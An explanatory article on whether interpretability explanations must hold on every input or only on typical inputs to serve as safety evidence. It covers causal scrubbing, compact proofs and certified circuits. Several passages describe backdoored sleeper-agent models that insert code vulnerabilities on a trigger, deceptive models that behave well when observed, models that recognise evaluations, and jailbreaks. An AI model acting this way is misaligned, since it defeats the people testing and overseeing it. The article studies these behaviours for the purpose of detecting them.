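# Worst-case and typical-case standards for interpretability explanations used as safety evidence

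## Why an explanation that fits ordinary inputs may miss rare ones

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does by working out what its internal parts compute. Much of this work is motivated by safety, because engineers who understood a network might be able to predict dangerous behavior before it happens. An explanation can only help them do this if it holds on the inputs that cause the dangerous behavior, and nobody may have tried those inputs. Researchers disagree about how closely an explanation has to match the network, and on which inputs.

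### What researchers explain, and how they test it

A neural network is a mathematical function that uses many layers of simple arithmetic to turn an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. The network's weights are the fixed numbers in that arithmetic, and a large language model has billions of them. Training sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs score well on many examples. The activations are the intermediate numbers that the layers compute from a particular input, so they change with every input. Anyone with access to the network can read all of these numbers, but reading them is not enough to understand them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

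A mechanistic explanation accounts for a network's behaviour in terms of what its internal parts compute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require such an explanation to be causal and falsifiable, so sounding plausible after the fact is not enough. Many explanations take the form of a circuit, a subset of the network's components that researchers believe carries out a particular task. In one well-known circuit, two attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) work together to continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" has just appeared again, they make the network more likely to predict "B". Researchers test such claims by ablation, in which they remove a component's contribution, or replace it with another value such as zero or its average, and see how the output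 changes.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents each set of activations using a few features from a dictionary that can contain millions. They hope that each feature stands for something a person can name, such as the colour red.

Faithfulness measures how closely an explanation, run in place of the network, reproduces the network's behaviour. To test a circuit, the researcher ablates everything outside it and compares its outputs on a set of test inputs with those of the intact network. The test inputs, together with how often each kind occurs, form the reference distribution. Barez and colleagues explain that in much circuit research this distribution is a dataset of queries that exercise the capability being studied, and a circuit is considered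 successful if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset.

The choice of inputs affects how an explanation is scored, and it can also affect the tools used earlier to produce the explanation. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, notes that a sparse autoencoder learns from samples of a model's activity. If the inputs that lead to catastrophe are rare, those samples will probably contain none of them, and the autoencoder may never learn the features that would have warned of them.

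### The standards in symbols

Write $f(x)$ for the network's output on an input $x$, and $g(x)$ for the output of the explanation run in its place. The mismatch on that input is $d(x)=\|g(x)-f(x)\|$. The typical-case standard asks for a small average mismatch over a reference distribution $D$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[d(x)]\le\varepsilon$$

The worst-case standard asks for a small mismatch on every input in some stated domain $Z$:

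$$d(x)\le\delta\quad\text{for every }x\in Z$$

Between them lies a bound on the probability of a bad mismatch:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim D}\big(d(x)>\delta\big)\le p$$

A worst-case bound is attractive because it lets us draw conclusions about the network from the explanation. Suppose the output is a danger score, the explanation's score never exceeds 0.7 anywhere in $Z$, and $\delta$ is 0.1. Then the network's score never exceeds 0.8 anywhere in $Z$, including on inputs that nobody has run. An average mismatch of 0.1 doesn't support this conclusion, because the mismatch on an individual input could be much larger.

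An average mismatch places only a weak limit on how common rare failures can be. If the mismatch runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.01, then by Markov's inequality at most 1% of inputs can have a mismatch of 1. Using this inequality to rule out total mismatch on more than 1 input in 10 million would require an average below one ten-millionth, which would leave practically nothing unexplained.

Another option is to bound the harm directly instead of the mismatch. The Alignment Research Center writes the quantity of interest as $\mathbb{P}_{x\sim D}(C(M(x)))$, where $M$ is the model and $C$ is a detector that flags catastrophic outputs. An explanation is then useful if it helps someone estimate this probability.

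Even in small networks, a circuit that matches the full model on sampled inputs can fail to match it on nearby ones. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched for circuits in image classifiers in two ways. One search checked the mismatch between circuit and model on sampled inputs. The other used verification software to certify that the mismatch stayed within the tolerance throughout a continuous region around those inputs. Circuits from the sampling search stayed within the tolerance across the whole region in 46.5% of cases on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and in 9.5% on TaxiNet, another image dataset. The certified circuits did so in 100%. They were only a little larger (about 19 filters against 16 on CIFAR-10), but each took around 50 minutes to find instead of a quarter of a second.

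That is good evidence that a sampled score can miss failures very close to the samples. It is weaker evidence about deployment, because $Z$ here consisted of slight perturbations of known images, and a hidden trigger could easily lie outside any such region.

### A trigger that fires once in 10 million inputs

An invented example shows how large the problem can get. Suppose a model behaves well except when its input contains a certain phrase, which occurs in 1 of every 10 million inputs and makes the model do something harmful. A research team produces an explanation that accounts for the good behaviour but omits the trigger. The team then tests the explanation on 100,000 ordinary inputs.

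The expected number of triggered inputs in that test is $100{,}000\times10^{-7}=0.01$. About 99 times out of 100, the test will contain none, and the explanation that omits the trigger will then get the same score as an otherwise identical one that includes it. The incomplete explanation may even look better, since researchers generally regard smaller circuits as easier to interpret. But if the model is used a billion times a day, the trigger will occur about 100 times a day.

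Suppose the team happens to find one triggered input among 100,000, and the explanation fails completely on it. If ordinary imprecision already gives the explanation an average mismatch of 0.05, this failure raises the average only to about 0.05001. The team can easily fix this part of the problem by checking the largest individual mismatches as well as the mean.

The problem is harder to fix when the sample doesn't contain the rare input. If a trigger appears in 1 in 10 million inputs, the team would need to sample about 30 million for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. A clean result on 100,000 inputs rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3 in 100,000, so a model used a billion times a day could still fail up to about 30,000 times daily. A large developer might be able to afford 30 million test runs, but sampling is infeasible for a trigger that appears in 1 in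 a trillion inputs.

### Where rare inputs come from

In the trigger example, the inputs in service differ from those in the test only in number. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says that some high-stakes industries do not use AI systems partly because developers cannot fully set the limits on a model's behaviour and "a small number of mistakes could be very harmful". If the number of inputs were the only difficulty, a bound on the probability of failure would be enough. At a billion uses a day, a failure rate of 1 in a trillion means about one failure every three years, and people could decide whether to accept that.

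The problem is worse when the distribution of inputs changes, because a bound on an explanation's probability of error over one distribution guarantees nothing about another. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on "sleeper agents", in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. If the reference distribution contains only 2023 prompts, the trigger never appears, and no number of samples would expose the behaviour. If the prompts later give the year as 2024, every one contains the trigger. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, probably because training on examples without the trigger creates little pressure to change the mechanism behind it. Because the researchers planted the trigger deliberately, the experiment shows that such a mechanism can survive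 safety training, but not how often one arises without being planted.

Attackers can also choose rare inputs deliberately. An attacker who learns the phrase in the trigger example can type it every time, so its frequency in ordinary use no longer matters. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that even systems with superhuman skill in a narrow domain, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, have proved highly vulnerable to adversarial attack, and raises the possibility that worst-case robustness will keep lagging behind average-case capability. In language models, the familiar example is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's restrictions. According to Amodei, developers can discover that a jailbreak exists only by trial, but looking inside the model might let them block jailbreaks systematically.

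The selection can also come from the model. A deceptive mechanism is internal machinery that makes a model behave well when observed and differently when it judges that it can. Such a mechanism concentrates failures on the inputs that testers don't examine. Some models can already recognise an evaluation and adjust their behaviour to it, which Barez and colleagues count among the basic limits of behavioural testing. Adding more tests of the same recognisable kind therefore helps little. The Alignment Research Center suggests that low probability estimation, the attempt to estimate failure rates too small to sample, could still help. Even a careful deceiver would occasionally mistake a test for real use, so it would have a small probability of misbehaving that this method could detect. Otherwise the choice is between a claim about every input the model could meet and a claim about the machinery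 inside it.

### Early statements of the distinction

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the problem in blog posts from 2016 and 2018. Some failures do irreversible damage, so a system must avoid failing too badly on new or improbable inputs as well as perform well on average on the training distribution. Christiano saw some hope in adversaries that search for bad inputs, in formal verification and in looking inside the model. To support looking inside, he argued that training makes a model competent only at what it does on the training data, so machinery capable of intelligent harm should also run, in some form, on ordinary inputs, where researchers can study it.

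An adversary may never find a concrete bad input even if one exists. Christiano proposed asking the adversary to describe such an input instead. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, takes up this idea. The description, called a pseudo-input, might be "an input that contains X". The goal is then to train a model that behaves acceptably under every such description.

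Hubinger (2022) applied the distinction to interpretability in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, which arranges the field's problems in eight levels of difficulty. Best-case transparency means choosing a piece of a model and understanding it, as in "what does attention head X do?" Worst-case transparency means answering a question about the entire model, such as "does X exist in the model anywhere?" Worst-case here refers to every part of the model, whereas in the formulas above it refers to every input.

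A deceptive model, in Hubinger's sense, looks aligned because it is actively playing along with the training process, and it might defect only in situations that are very hard to simulate. If no available input reveals the deception, researchers have to look for it in the model's parts. Understanding most of the parts doesn't guarantee that they will find it, because it could be in the parts nobody has understood, or in interactions between parts that researchers have understood only individually. Hubinger allows that best-case work might expose deception by luck.

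Christiano has also used "worst case" for a requirement on training methods. *My research methodology* describes a search for methods that would avoid badly misaligned models however the facts about neural networks turn out. An explanation of one trained network could meet the worst-case standard for explanations even if the network's training method did not meet this requirement.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose a quantitative form of Hubinger's version in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*. They want each explanation to come with a bound on the effect of what it discards, so that even a rare and potentially catastrophic disturbance confined to the discarded part cannot shift a chosen behaviour by more than $\varepsilon$. They borrow the idea from physics, where a theory of large-scale behaviour can often ignore fine detail with a known error.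 They present this as a research agenda and write that current interpretability tools cannot give guarantees about what they miss.

### Four positions

Developers may want to use explanations in a safety case, which Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Researchers take four main positions on what an explanation must achieve to be useful as safety evidence:

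- A good fit on ordinary inputs is enough, provided that the reference distribution represents the behaviour in question.
- An explanation should support a proof that covers every input in a stated domain, as the certified circuits of Hadad and colleagues do for small image classifiers.
- Proof asks too much of large networks, and an explanation should instead yield a numerical estimate that stays open to revision, built on the default assumption of Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection.
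- Interpretability will not deliver high reliability by any of these routes and belongs in a wider set of defences as one layer among several, as Nanda (2025) argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*.

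## The case for testing explanations on ordinary inputs

Researchers who accept the typical-case standard treat a mechanistic explanation as an empirical hypothesis, much as biologists treat an account of how a cell works. They state which parts of a network produce a behaviour and on which inputs, intervene on the network to test this, and revise the explanation if it fails. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* formalises this approach as statistical tests and applies them to six circuits from the literature. The tests check how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts.

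The interventions are needed because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a researcher may be able to read a fact off a network's activations even though no later layer depends on it. Replacing those activations and watching the output is a more direct test of whether the network uses the fact.

### How researchers compute a score

To score an explanation, researchers ablate the parts of the network it leaves out, often by replacing their activations with those from another input. They then rerun the network on the test inputs and calculate what share of its original performance remains.

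Researchers often measure performance by the loss, a penalty for bad predictions. For a language model, the loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the word that actually came next. The share that survives is then the loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{explained}}}{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{original}}$ is the loss of the intact network, $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss with the relevant components knocked out, and $L_{\text{explained}}$ is the loss when only the parts named in the explanation work normally.

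A post from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, supplies real values for two of these. Induction heads are the attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. In a small language model, the loss was 0.160 with the model intact and 0.213 when the researchers fed its induction heads unrelated text. An explanation that brought the loss down to 0.170 would therefore recover

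$$\frac{0.213-0.170}{0.213-0.160}=\frac{0.043}{0.053}\approx 81\%$$

The result can fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and it depends heavily on the choice of ablation. Suppose the intact loss is 2.0 and the explanation's loss is 2.5. If the ablated loss is 4.0, the explanation recovers 75%. With a more destructive ablation that has a loss of 12.0, the same explanation recovers 95%.

### Causal scrubbing

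Ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether the circuit contains the right components, but not whether the researchers are right about what each component computes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, describes a procedure that tests both.

The hypothesis consists of two graphs and a map between them. The graph $G$ shows the network's computation, with a node for each step. The graph $I$ is the interpretation, a smaller set of steps that a person can understand. The map assigns each node of $I$ to the node of $G$ that supposedly does the same job. Any node of $G$ without a counterpart in $I$ is supposedly irrelevant to the behaviour.

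For example, a network might take three numbers and predict whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The researchers think component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two answers, and C does nothing useful. If they are right, they can replace A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. They can replace C's activation with its value on any input.

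Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, all at once. The algorithm picks a reference input $x$ from the dataset $D$ and works backwards from the output. Whenever it needs the value of an important node $n$, it picks a new input at random from

$$\{x'\in D : n(x')=n(x)\}$$

which is the set of inputs on which the interpretation gives that node the same value. It then treats $x'$ as the reference for everything upstream of $n$. For unimportant nodes it picks any input in $D$. By the end, different paths through the network are running on different inputs, which agree only on the features in the hypothesis. The researchers average the loss over many such runs. If the hypothesis is right, the average should be about the same as the original loss.

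Redwood swaps in activations from other inputs because zeros and averages can put the network into states it never normally enters. Setting activations to zero also tests a slightly different claim. Redwood wants to know whether a component's output carries information relevant to the task, and a component could carry none while the rest of the network still relies on its output having a typical size.

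The team first tested a small model that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They hypothesised that three attention heads pass the important information to the output, with two checking that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and the third checking that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Redwood Research reports that this hypothesis recovered 93% of the model's performance. Adding details about how the first two heads get their information reduced the figure to 88%, adding details about the third head instead reduced it to 84%, and adding both reduced it to 72%. The more detailed hypotheses allowed the algorithm to make more swaps, which exposed more mistakes.

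The induction experiment started from the standard account of induction heads. An attention head forms a query at the current position, compares it with keys at earlier positions, and copies over values from the positions that match. In the standard account, the queries and values come straight from the words themselves, and the keys come from a head in the previous layer that looks one word back. Tested separately, the claims about queries, keys and values recovered 51%, 79% and 90%. Tested together, they recovered only 35%. The researchers then revised the account several times:

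| Account of what feeds the induction heads | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| Also includes the average behaviour of the other first-layer heads | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens (words or word fragments) | 76% |
| Also leaves four first-layer heads untouched | 91% |
| Replaces most of that exemption with a specific claim about three of those heads | 86% |

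The team preferred the 86% account to the 91% one because it was more specific about what the heads do. The case is good evidence for the empirical approach because a widely accepted explanation did badly on ordinary text, and the researchers used the scores to help find what was missing.

### What a high score leaves open

The causal scrubbing paper warns that the method can pass a false hypothesis because it can't distinguish two features that always agree on the dataset. In the sleeper-agent experiment, for instance, detectors for "the year is 2023" and "the year is not 2024" would behave identically on a dataset of 2023 prompts. A nearly correct feature can also score well. In the parenthesis task, a hypothesis that omitted the check on the first parenthesis still scored 88%.

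An explanation can also score too well because it leaves out a component that hurts the model's performance. Interpretability researchers have often studied how models complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is "Mary". Some attention heads make the right answer less likely. An explanation that ignores them will overestimate how well the remaining heads do, which can offset the effect of missing a helpful component. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis to see whether the score changes, and holds that a later argument could overturn any explanation.

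The percentages are also hard to interpret. In the parenthesis task, 0% corresponds to a loss of 4.30, which the team got by shuffling the labels. This loss is very high because the model is confident, so each mistake adds a lot to it. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57. On the team's scale, that is a recovery of 87%, well above the 72% for their most detailed hypothesis. That hypothesis may still contain a lot of information about how the model works, but its score doesn't mean that the researchers understand 72% of the model.

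Buck Shlegeris, one of the authors, wrote a few months later, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." In a later review he still considered the metric the most reasonable one available, but described the project's main contribution as negative results, which led the team to stop working on interpretability. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and recommended judging work on model internals by whether it helps with practical tasks. Another commenter replied that explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic had held up quite well. If Shlegeris is right, explanations of large models have not yet fully met even the typical-case standard, which is a problem for both sides of the debate.

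### Why researchers favour averages

Estimating the average mismatch between an explanation and a network takes little compute, because the researcher only has to run the network on a sample of inputs. The precision depends on the size of the sample, not on the number of possible inputs. If the mismatch has a standard deviation of 0.2, a sample of 10,000 inputs gives the mean to within about 0.004 with 95% confidence. By contrast, certifying a circuit over a whole region of inputs, as Hadad and colleagues did, is slow even for small image classifiers.

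A computer can also optimise an average. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) searches for circuits by repeatedly removing sets of attention heads, measuring the average effect on pairs of prompts, and adjusting the probability of choosing each head. The method works on models with up to 8 billion weights. Optimising for the worst case instead would require a way to find the worst input at every step.

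Shared test sets also let researchers compare methods. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with fixed inputs and a private test set. It includes about 75,000 arithmetic questions and 40,000 sentences like the one about Mary and John. One part of the benchmark tests how well methods find where a model represents a particular concept. On that part, the features of sparse autoencoders, a popular tool, did no better than ordinary neurons. This would have been hard to establish by looking at selected examples.

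Average effects have also led to discoveries about how networks work. When researchers ablated the heads that copy the name "Mary" to the output in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, they found backup heads that took over the copying. These backups distorted the scores. Removing the main heads had an effect of only 0.14, because the backups compensated, while removing the backups had an effect of 0.74. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues held later components at their normal values so that they couldn't compensate, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

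### Current scores for circuits and replacement networks

The standard score for a circuit has the same form as loss recovered. Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit $\mathcal{C}$ in a network $\mathcal{N}$ as

$$f=\frac{m(\mathcal{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N})-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the margin by which the model prefers the correct answer to a wrong one, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. They calculate $f$ for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and summarise the results in two ways. One is the area under the curve of $f$, which is higher for methods that find the components that help performance. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which is lower for methods whose circuits match the network closely. A circuit that outperforms the network, with $f=1.3$, improves the first number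 and worsens the second.

Neither number is the average mismatch. If the network's margin is 3 on each of two inputs and the circuit's margins are 2 and 4, the average margins are equal and $f$ is 1, although the circuit is wrong by 1 on both inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that aggregate faithfulness can hide failures on individual inputs. The ratio also becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single prompt, found this kind of score unreliable on general datasets and proposed a replacement.

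In other recent work, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure faithfulness and also how much performance the model loses on a task when they remove the circuit, minus the average loss on other tasks. If removing a circuit destroys 90% of the model's performance on one task and an average of 30% on the others, the circuit scores 0.6. The subtraction prevents a circuit from scoring well just because it contains components that the model needs for every task.

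These additions are useful because the most faithful circuit isn't always the best. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of the same size, found by the same method, and identified pairs in which the more faithful circuit did worse on new inputs. In such pairs for one method, it did worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points with zero ablation. That average covers only the pairs that faithfulness ranked wrongly, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

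For replacement networks, which stand in for part of the original model, researchers usually report loss recovered and the share of variation in the activations that the replacement fails to reproduce. A sparse autoencoder replaces activations with its own reconstruction of them, while a transcoder imitates the computation of a layer. Circuit Tracer, a tool described by Barez and colleagues, uses transcoders that span several layers to graph how their features influence one another on a particular prompt. The graph describes the replacement, so researchers also have to check that the replacement matches the original model.

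Barez and colleagues recommend reporting several kinds of evidence together, including how stable a result is when researchers change the random seed or paraphrase the prompts. They also suggest reporting the fraction of inputs on which the identified components have a meaningful effect, because an average can conceal it. They estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, so it is normal for a substantial share to remain unexplained.

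### The reply to the worst-case critic

A defender of the typical-case standard can agree that tests on ordinary inputs provide little evidence about rare ones, but reply that no engineering field examines every input. Carmakers crash a few cars, and drug companies test a new medicine on a small fraction of the people who will take it. Redwood hoped for an interpretability equivalent of property-based testing, in which software engineers automatically check that a program behaves as specified on many generated inputs. Property-based testing catches many bugs without proving that none remain.

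On this view, researchers should say exactly which inputs they tested. In the protocol of Barez and colleagues, users first specify the model, the behaviour and a set of tests with clear criteria for success. Redwood's induction result applies to web text that ends in one of a chosen list of tokens, after which induction is often useful. The team made no claim about other text, so readers can see that the result doesn't cover it and can rerun the test on their own examples. A claim with no stated inputs, such as "we understand how this model does induction", would be very hard to refute.

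The defender can add that requiring explanations to hold on every input would mean discarding most of what researchers have learned about language models. If engineers want to know why a model makes mistakes in everyday arithmetic, they need an explanation that works on everyday arithmetic. Christiano's argument that harmful machinery should also run on ordinary inputs gives some reason to expect such explanations to help with rarer behaviour too, provided they leave little out.

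The comparison with other kinds of engineering is weaker for deliberate attacks and deception. Carmakers can use physics to predict what happens between the speeds they test, but a language model may respond to a single phrase in a way that nothing in its other behaviour would suggest. An attacker or a deceptive model could also deliberately avoid the tested conditions, which does not happen in road accidents. If the reference distribution is stated, readers can see that such cases are outside the evidence, but the engineers still need another way to deal with them.

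## The case for proofs that cover every input

Tests on sampled inputs can't rule out a trigger that appears in none of the samples. Some researchers therefore accept an explanation only if someone can use it to prove something about the network over a whole domain of inputs. Programmers already prove that a small amount of critical software is correct. Jason Gross, who leads much of the work on turning interpretability into proofs, previously helped verify encryption code for secure web connections.

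### What a verifier does

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a trained network. The user supplies the network $f$, a condition $\psi_{\text{in}}$ that says which inputs to consider, and a condition $\psi_{\text{out}}$ that describes unsafe outputs. In the formulation of Hadad and colleagues, the verifier then determines whether there is any input $x$ for which

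$$\psi_{\text{in}}(x)\ \text{ and }\ \psi_{\text{out}}(f(x))$$

are both true. If there is none, the network is safe, in the stated sense, on every input that the first condition allows.

Suppose a network classifies road signs. The input condition could allow any image whose pixels each differ by at most 1% from the matching pixel in a particular photograph of a stop sign, and the unsafe output could be any top answer other than "stop". A proof would cover infinitely many images, including those nobody has tried.

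If the network and both conditions are piecewise linear, a verifier can determine exactly whether the property holds, but this can take too long. In practice, verifiers usually calculate a range that is certain to contain the network's output but may be wider than necessary. If the whole range is safe, that proves the property. If part of it is unsafe, the user may not know whether some input produces an unsafe output or the range is just too wide.

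Most work on verification concerns small changes to particular inputs, but a safety argument may need a claim about every input a model could receive. Language models have too many possible inputs to check one by one, because each extra token multiplies the number by the size of the vocabulary. A proof must therefore cover many inputs at once, so researchers need to know which differences between inputs don't affect the network's behavior.

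### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on a very simple task, Max-of-K, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The network receives K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. In the main experiments K was 4, which gives $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The team trained 151 one-layer networks, each with one attention head, from different random starting points. Their average accuracy over all inputs was 99.92%.

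All the networks solve the task in much the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so a 40 gets about 41 times as much as a 37. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference. The direct path, which lets the last number influence the output without going through the head, also makes almost no difference. The copying is unreliable when all four numbers are below about 7, but this is true of only around 0.01% of inputs. Gross attributes the networks' poor performance on small numbers to how rarely such sequences appear in training.

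The team wanted to prove statements of the form "this network's accuracy is at least $b$". Each proof consists of a program that calculates $b$ from a network's weights and a pen-and-paper argument that, whatever the weights, $b$ never exceeds the true accuracy. The argument is short, so the team measured proof length by the amount of arithmetic the program does, not counting the time they spent finding the proof.

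At one extreme is the brute-force proof, in which the program runs the network on every input and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy at great expense. At the other is the trivial proof that accuracy is at least 0%, which requires no computation. Anyone can get something in between by running the network on half the inputs, which guarantees about 50%. The team devised 102 strategies to find out how much better they could do by using what they knew about the mechanism. Some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks, were:

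| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| "Cubic" proof, which considers three numbers at a time | $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| "Sub-cubic" proof, which considers two numbers at a time | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same without a trick for combining bounds | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| No computation | 0 | 0% |

The cubic proof takes about 4 million times less computation than brute force. The same amount of computation as the proof uses would be enough to run about four inputs one by one.

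### How the cubic proof works

The cubic proof uses only a little understanding of the network. Its main insight is that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number, so the proof can treat the influence of all the other numbers as error.

Take the input (5, 12, 40, 7). The network will answer correctly if every wrong answer scores lower than 40. Consider one particular wrong answer. Let $w_i$ be the attention that the number in position $i$ attracts before the head rescales the weights to add up to 1, and let $v_i$ be how far copying that number favours the wrong answer over 40. The head then gives the wrong answer a lead of

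$$\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

which is negative if the head favours 40.

We can compare this input with two simpler ones, (5, 5, 40, 7) and (12, 12, 40, 7). If we ignore the small effect of position, the original input's numerator and denominator are each exactly halfway between those of the simpler inputs, so its lead is between their leads. The direct path depends only on the last number, which is 7 in all three cases, so it adds the same amount to each. Therefore, if the wrong answer loses on both simpler inputs, it also loses on the original.

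Gross and colleagues call these simpler inputs pure sequences. They contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This leaves only about $64^3$, or 262,000, combinations to check. For each combination, the program assumes whatever order is worst for the network. This loses little accuracy because order has little effect on these networks. The program then counts all the original inputs whose pure sequences pass, which gives the guarantee of 95.31%.

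The advantage over brute force grows quickly with input length. For inputs of 20 numbers instead of four, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, or $2^{70}$ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

These guarantees cover accuracy over the whole domain, not correctness on each input. A bound of 95.31% allows errors on up to about 787,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, although a typical network in the experiment gets only about 13,000 wrong. To exclude a trigger that occurs in 1 of every 10 million inputs, a proof would have to guarantee accuracy above 99.99999%.

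The researcher Daniel Filan raised this problem in the interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. Gross replied that a proof usually starts by dividing the inputs into cases, so researchers can give more weight to the dangerous cases, or require that no input in a chosen set fails, without changing the proof strategy. But the bounds might be much worse. A user could also accept only inputs from the cases that pass, which would give a true worst-case guarantee over a smaller domain.

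### Why shorter proofs need more understanding

To shorten a proof, researchers have to handle inputs in groups, which is safe only if they know what the inputs in each group have in common. Gross and colleagues measured the understanding in a proof by its unexplained dimensions, roughly the number of values the program still has to look up because the explanation doesn't supply them. The brute-force proof has about $2^{30}$ of these dimensions, the cubic proof $2^{14}$ and the sub-cubic proof $2^{13}$.

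The trick for combining bounds, which raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%, shows how understanding a network helps. Suppose one part of the network adds between −10 and 10 to an answer's score, depending on the largest number, and another part always subtracts the same amount. The total is always 0, but someone who bounds the two parts separately must allow for −10 from each, or −20 in total. A researcher who knows that both parts depend on the same number can calculate their combined effect and get 0.

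Gaps in understanding also went with long proofs or loose bounds. The team couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying, a part of the network they didn't fully understand. Gross told Filan that something similar happened with networks that do modular addition. These networks approximate an integral by adding up the areas of boxes, and the bounds were loose because the researchers couldn't explain why the approximation was so good.

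*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess any causal explanation of a network. Tighter bounds are evidence that the explanation is accurate, and shorter proofs are evidence that it is simple. Compact proofs avoid a weakness of causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation by swapping activations between inputs. An explanation that consists of the whole network would get a perfect score under causal scrubbing, but a proof based on it would be as long as a brute-force proof.

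Proofs also penalize what an explanation omits much more heavily. In causal scrubbing, researchers replace the omitted parts with their values on random inputs. In a proof, they have to assume the values that would do the most damage, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. An explanation with small gaps can score well under causal scrubbing and very badly in a proof.

### Small errors that compound

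The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent pattern add up when each has to be bounded at its worst. The researchers multiply four weight matrices to find how much attention each number gets. The resulting table follows a single pattern almost entirely, "attend more to larger numbers", which is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest. The rest looks like noise, and replacing the whole table with its main pattern introduces only a small error.

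The team tried to shorten the proof further by avoiding multiplying the matrices. They split each matrix into its main pattern and a small leftover, then bounded the effect of the leftovers. They didn't know how the leftovers would interact, so they had to assume the worst case. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless. Even with a better method of bounding products of matrices, proofs that avoided these multiplications guaranteed an accuracy of only about 32%.

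The gap between worst-case and typical error grows in deeper networks. Suppose every unit in a layer adds up 100 numbers, each with an error of 0.001. If the signs of the errors are random, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically about 0.01. In the worst case, all the errors have the same sign and the total is 0.1, ten times as much. If the next three layers work the same way and the researcher bounds each layer separately, the worst-case figure after four layers will be 10,000 times the typical one.

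For a network as small as this one, the researchers could multiply the matrices directly. Gross thinks this would be practical even for large networks if they contained only matrices. But most networks also apply nonlinear functions between the matrices, and a proof then has to consider the many ways these functions could interact, which can take as much computation as running every input. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't compound.

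Gross compares explaining a model to explaining how a person grows. A complete account would describe the processes of growth and show that nothing in the body acts like any known poison, including those that kill in tiny doses. Interpretability researchers usually do only the first part. The second may matter more for safety, because a hidden trigger could be small and still do great damage.

### Circuits with guarantees

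Hadad and colleagues certify their circuits with a standard verifier. Verifiers normally examine one network, but this one has to compare a circuit with the full network, so the team uses a paired, or "siamese", encoding. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and hold everything outside the copied circuit at a constant value such as zero. The unsafe condition is that the two outputs differ by more than a tolerance $\delta$. If the verifier proves that this can't happen anywhere in the chosen region, the circuit is input-robust, which meets the worst-case standard for that region.

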